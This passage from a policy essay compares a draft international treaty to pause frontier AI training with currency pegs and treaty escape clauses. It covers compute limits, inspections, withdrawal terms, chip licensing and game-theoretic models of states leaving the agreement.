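Further training of existing models is capped lower, at 10²³ calculations. Some developers have already used more than the main limit would allow. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations.

To enforce the limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At their full rated speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² calculations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

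An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus, and a technical body would run it from day to day. The head of that body could change the training limits immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This resembles Flood and Isard's combination of a simple rule and emergency discretion, with a time limit added to the discretion.

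The draft treaty needs a way to adjust because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a legal training run of 10²⁴ calculations could produce a model that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make AI more capable or easier to train.

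Under the draft agreement, a government that suspects a violation can demand an explanation within five days. The Council can order an inspection, and the country must grant access within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require the offender to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and, as a last resort, launching military strikes. Any member can take such action on credible evidence that another state is trying to build superintelligence, even if that state never joined. The other members agree not to retaliate.

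The consensus rule makes the Council much weaker against its own members. Inspections need the Council's unanimous approval, and the draft does not exclude an accused member from the vote, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The main deterrent for either country would be what the other might do alone. The draft partly provides for this by having both countries run their own verification and receive everything the technical body learns.

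### Leaving the draft treaty

The treaty has no end date. A member can withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests", a standard phrase from arms control. During the notice period, it must remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves.

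Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the precedents they found. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year. They want higher barriers because a country that left to build superintelligence might lead others to follow. They also recognize that barriers can fail, as they did when North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

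The withdrawal terms could make cheating in secret more attractive than leaving lawfully. A state that gives notice loses its chips before it is free to use them, while a state that cheats keeps its chips until someone catches it. The terms would mainly suit a government that wants to leave for reasons other than building more powerful AI.

The draft also has no equivalent of the wartime suspension of gold convertibility. The technical body can exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars from the training limits, but the articles on revision and withdrawal do not let a member suspend its obligations. They also do not specify when the restrictions should end. Elsewhere, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for ending them, including years of success in making AI systems pursue their developers' goals and strong controls on misuse. Under the draft's voting rules,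 either the United States or China could still block the end of the ban after these conditions were met.

### What makes an escape clause useful

Like Flood and Isard's work on monetary rules, research on treaties suggests that using an escape clause should cost something.

The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner made this argument about trade agreements in 2001. In their model, two governments agree to keep tariffs low without knowing how strongly their own industries will later demand protection. Without an escape clause, a government under extreme pressure breaks the agreement and cooperation collapses. An escape clause lets that government raise tariffs for a while, accept a penalty and then return to the agreement. Governments use the clause all the time if the penalty is too small, and break the agreement instead if it is too large.

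Under world trade rules, a country that protected an industry from a surge of imports normally had to compensate its trading partners or accept retaliation. Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt tested whether such flexibility helps cooperation by studying laws that let governments impose extra tariffs on unfairly cheap imports. They found that countries with these laws were more likely to join the World Trade Organization and promised lower tariffs. The researchers tried to correct for the possibility that governments already planning to open their markets were more likely to pass such laws.

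A limited duration can also make a commitment less frightening. Barbara Koremenos argued that governments unsure how an agreement will affect them should try it for a fixed period and then renegotiate. Her main example was the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some countries without nuclear weapons did not want to commit forever before they knew how inspections would affect their civilian nuclear industries, so the negotiators settled on 25 years. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. In a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations, Koremenos found that limited durations were more common where uncertainty was high, though researchers had to judge how uncertain the negotiators had been.

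The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties in the six decades after 1945. He describes exit clauses as a kind of insurance. A government may accept a more demanding treaty if it can leave when things turn out badly, but the option to leave also makes its promise less reliable.

These findings apply unevenly to AI. Trade can recover from a few years of extra tariffs, so allowing temporary exemptions for a fee may strengthen a trade agreement. Scher and colleagues think nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. If they are right, no fee would make a temporary exemption safe.

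The argument for a limited duration applies better to AI. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is and would learn more during a pause, so a ten-year treaty might attract members that would refuse a permanent one. But an end date would give every member a reason to prepare for the race that might follow. The draft instead calls for a review conference every three years, which lets governments learn without setting an end date for the restrictions. Only the Council could act on the conference's findings.

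### Licenses that expire and limits that tighten

The treaty's restrictions would depend mostly on inspectors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes building more of the enforcement into the chips themselves. Its "Compute Pause Button" would temporarily halt training worldwide above a certain number of calculations. An expert panel would regularly revise the threshold as training became more efficient.

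One proposed tool is offline licensing. Each chip gets a budget of calculations, and when it has used them up, it shuts down or slows severely until an authority renews its license. The authority can begin a pause by refusing renewals and end it by granting them again. The paper cites an estimate that manufacturers could add this to existing chips within a year through a software update, but a well-funded group might defeat it. More secure hardware would take several years to develop. Ordinary penalties such as fines, export bans and the loss of access to chip-making tools would back up the licenses.

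Unlike a currency peg, which continues until a government abandons it, a chip license ends unless somebody renews it. If the United States and China both had to approve renewals, either could stop the other's chips from working soon after the other left an agreement. Scher and colleagues list such licenses as an optional addition to their proposed treaty. But a government could also refuse renewals to win an unrelated dispute, and the other would have good reason to fear this before signing.

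Another idea is to base the limit on breakout time, which is how long a rule-breaker would need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. One version for AI aims for two to three years, so that even if the estimate is badly wrong, there should still be about a year to respond. If someone leaked a better training method, the permitted level would fall, and developers might have to destroy models that had been legal the day before.

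A breakout-time rule measures how much warning the other members would get, which is what matters most to them. But it depends on a forecast that experts will dispute. It also does not specify how long the pause should last or how a state could leave it.

### Could the United States promise restraint?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a promise by one country instead of a treaty. If the United States might soon have AI powerful enough to overwhelm its rivals, they could attack first to prevent this. The United States would therefore benefit from convincing them that it would never use such AI to threaten their survival.

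Patell and Guest model the choice that an aggressive government would face after gaining this advantage. If it gains V by using the advantage and loses m by breaking its promise, it keeps the promise only if

m ≥ V

V could be enormous. An ordinary loss of reputation may be far too small to outweigh it, and so may a sum of money that looks huge today but would be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. Spending money in advance to show good intentions does not help, because an aggressive government would pay the same amount, wait until it had the advantage and then use it.

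A more promising option is for a country to hand over something it would lose only if it broke its word. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This avoids setting a date for returning the deposit, after which the United States would be free to attack. The arrangement could still fail if the United States captured the chips while attacking its rival.

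Patell and Guest also consider automatic penalties, such as a switch that cuts power to important military data centers if sensors detect an American first strike. One reason to make a penalty automatic is that punishment can itself be time-inconsistent. Threatening to strike a data center may deter a breach, but if a breach happens anyway, the states that made the threat may prefer to negotiate, especially if the offender has nuclear weapons. This problem could also weaken the Protective Actions in the draft treaty.

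The Iran agreement had a partly automatic penalty. Any participant could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month. Patell and Guest are unsure whether an AI penalty should include a similar vote to stop it. A very powerful state might use the vote to escape punishment, but without a vote, a false alarm could be disastrous.

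### When each state expects the other to leave

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Fear of a secret project could end an agreement that both sides would rather keep.

Two states each gain s and lose c by leaving a treaty. A state that expects the other to leave gains a further h by leaving too, because it would fall behind if it stayed. So a state leaves if s is greater than c when it expects the other to stay, or if s + h is greater than c when it expects the other to leave.

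| Exit cost c | Fear of being left behind h | Both stay | Expectations decide | Both leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | s below 4 | s from 4 to 10 | s above 10 |
| 20 | 6 | s below 14 | s from 14 to 20 | s above 20 |
| 10 | 2 | s below 8 | s from 8 to 10 | s above 10 |

In the middle range, the states keep the treaty if they trust each other and abandon it if they don't. Similarly, in Obstfeld's models, the same economy could have rare or frequent devaluations. Doubling the penalty for leaving moves this range upward but doesn't narrow it. It also doubles the damage whenever the treaty fails.

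Whether the higher exit cost is worthwhile depends on the likely size of the gain from leaving, s. Suppose s is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 25. With an exit cost of 10, trusting states leave 60 percent of the time and suspicious ones 84 percent. With a cost of 20, these figures fall to 20 and 44 percent. The average exit cost per state falls from 6 to 4 if states trust each other, but rises from 8.4 to 8.8 if they don't, because the higher cost of each exit outweighs the drop in the number of exits. If each exit also risks a catastrophe, preventing some of them may justify this increase.

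Reducing h narrows the range in which fear can end the treaty. A long breakout time would reduce h because the remaining states would have time to respond before a leaver got far ahead. The draft treaty's requirement that a leaver first give up its chips would also reduce h, provided the leaver has no others hidden.

The example assumes that both states would gain the same amount from leaving and know what that amount is. Real governments would have to guess each other's gain, and a wrong guess could end the treaty even when neither wanted to leave.

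### Which monetary problems could return

A government that expects an AI treaty to fail has reason to hide chips before inspectors arrive, much as savers who expected a devaluation moved their money out early. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought governments probably had no large secret facilities yet but might build them as they recognized AI's strategic value.

Even a modest hidden stock of 10,000 H100s could, at full rated speed, complete a training run of ten times the treaty's limit in about 12 days, although real runs are slower. A member with hidden chips would lose less by leaving, because it would not have to surrender them. Suspicion that such chips existed would also make every other member more afraid of being left behind.

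In Argentina the danger was that too few people had protected themselves against a break in the peg, but under an AI treaty the danger could come from governments hiding chips to protect themselves against a break. Long negotiations would make this worse by giving governments more time to hide them. The draft suggests that countries begin tracking chips before any treaty starts, using manufacturers' sales records and other sources. This would limit how many chips a government could hide, but a government might also learn from this tracking that a treaty was coming.

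Just as Argentina's provinces got around the peg by issuing their own paper money, AI developers could get around a limit on training through activity it does not count. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that a developer could split a large run into smaller ones that each stay within the limit. They also consider restricting how fast chips can exchange data, but cite Google DeepMind research in which developers trained models across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual data traffic.

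Developers can also improve a finished model without training it further, for example by giving it better instructions. The draft treaty's list of controlled training methods does not cover this, though its technical body would watch for such gains and could propose tighter limits. The ban on research closes another gap but would be hard to police. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A useful new training method might also be known only to a few people, whereas the provinces' paper money circulated openly.

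Leaving the treaty, like leaving a hard peg, could also hurt the whole population. Hospitals, companies and public offices would lose the large data centers they relied on, and the harm would be greater in countries that depended more on permitted AI. As with Argentina's dollar debts, this prospect might keep a government in the treaty, but if it left anyway, much of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

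Obstfeld's penalty for devaluing fell on the policymaker personally. The draft treaty includes asset restrictions and visa bans among the steps that come before Protective Actions. If governments aimed these sanctions at the leaders responsible for a violation, the sanctions would be closer to Obstfeld's penalty than the loss of a country's chips would be. They would probably be too weak to deter leaders who believed that superintelligence would make their country dominant. Military strikes would be a stronger deterrent, but could harm neighboring countries and lead to a wider war.

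### Where the comparison with money breaks down

Interest rates and forward exchange rates gave the public some idea of how long traders expected a peg to last. An AI treaty would have no such market price. Forecasters could estimate its chance of failing, but they would know little about secret facilities. Governments would therefore lack an early warning, though Argentina's currency premium showed that this kind of warning is unreliable. Without a price to trade on, speculators also could not profit by attacking the treaty. Any panic would have to come from governments, and a few of them might react to a false report as quickly as frightened depositors.

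People could see immediately when a country stopped redeeming its currency for gold, but a state might break an AI treaty for months before anyone noticed. Patell and Guest note that even an honest country can't easily prove that it has no secret AI systems. Proving this might require letting rivals track much of its computing hardware. Outsiders might therefore struggle to verify that a member was obeying the basic rule, let alone that an emergency justified an exception.

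A lapse in an AI agreement would also be much harder to reverse than a suspension of the gold standard. Britain could restore its old gold parity after a long wartime suspension. A state that trained a dangerous model during a lapse could delete it later, but its researchers would remember how they had made it, and copies might survive. Scher and colleagues argue that once such a model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. An exception for war, the main one under the gold standard, would be dangerous in an AI agreement because governments at war would have the strongest reason to build the most powerful systems.

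If the technical body tightens a limit unnecessarily, it can loosen it again after 30 days and developers lose only some time, but if it loosens a limit by mistake, it may not be able to undo what developers build. An AI treaty can therefore give the body discretion to tighten limits quickly while making them slow to relax. A currency peg can't use the same asymmetry, because changing the parity in either direction transfers wealth between borrowers and lenders.

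Reputation is also likely to give AI agreements weaker support. In Barro and Gordon's model, reputation fails if everyone knows when the last round will be. Patell and Guest similarly argue that states usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the country that broke it, but that a state that expects AI to make it dominant may not care about those dealings.

Some promises would still have value. Rivals may doubt that such dominance is possible, or that the United States would reach it first or want to abuse it. Patell and Guest argue that moderate assurances might then be enough to prevent a war. Rivals who expected to catch up would need those assurances only until they did. Reputation would help most if governments expected AI to develop slowly enough that they would still need one another's cooperation for years. They would then also have less reason to leave a treaty.
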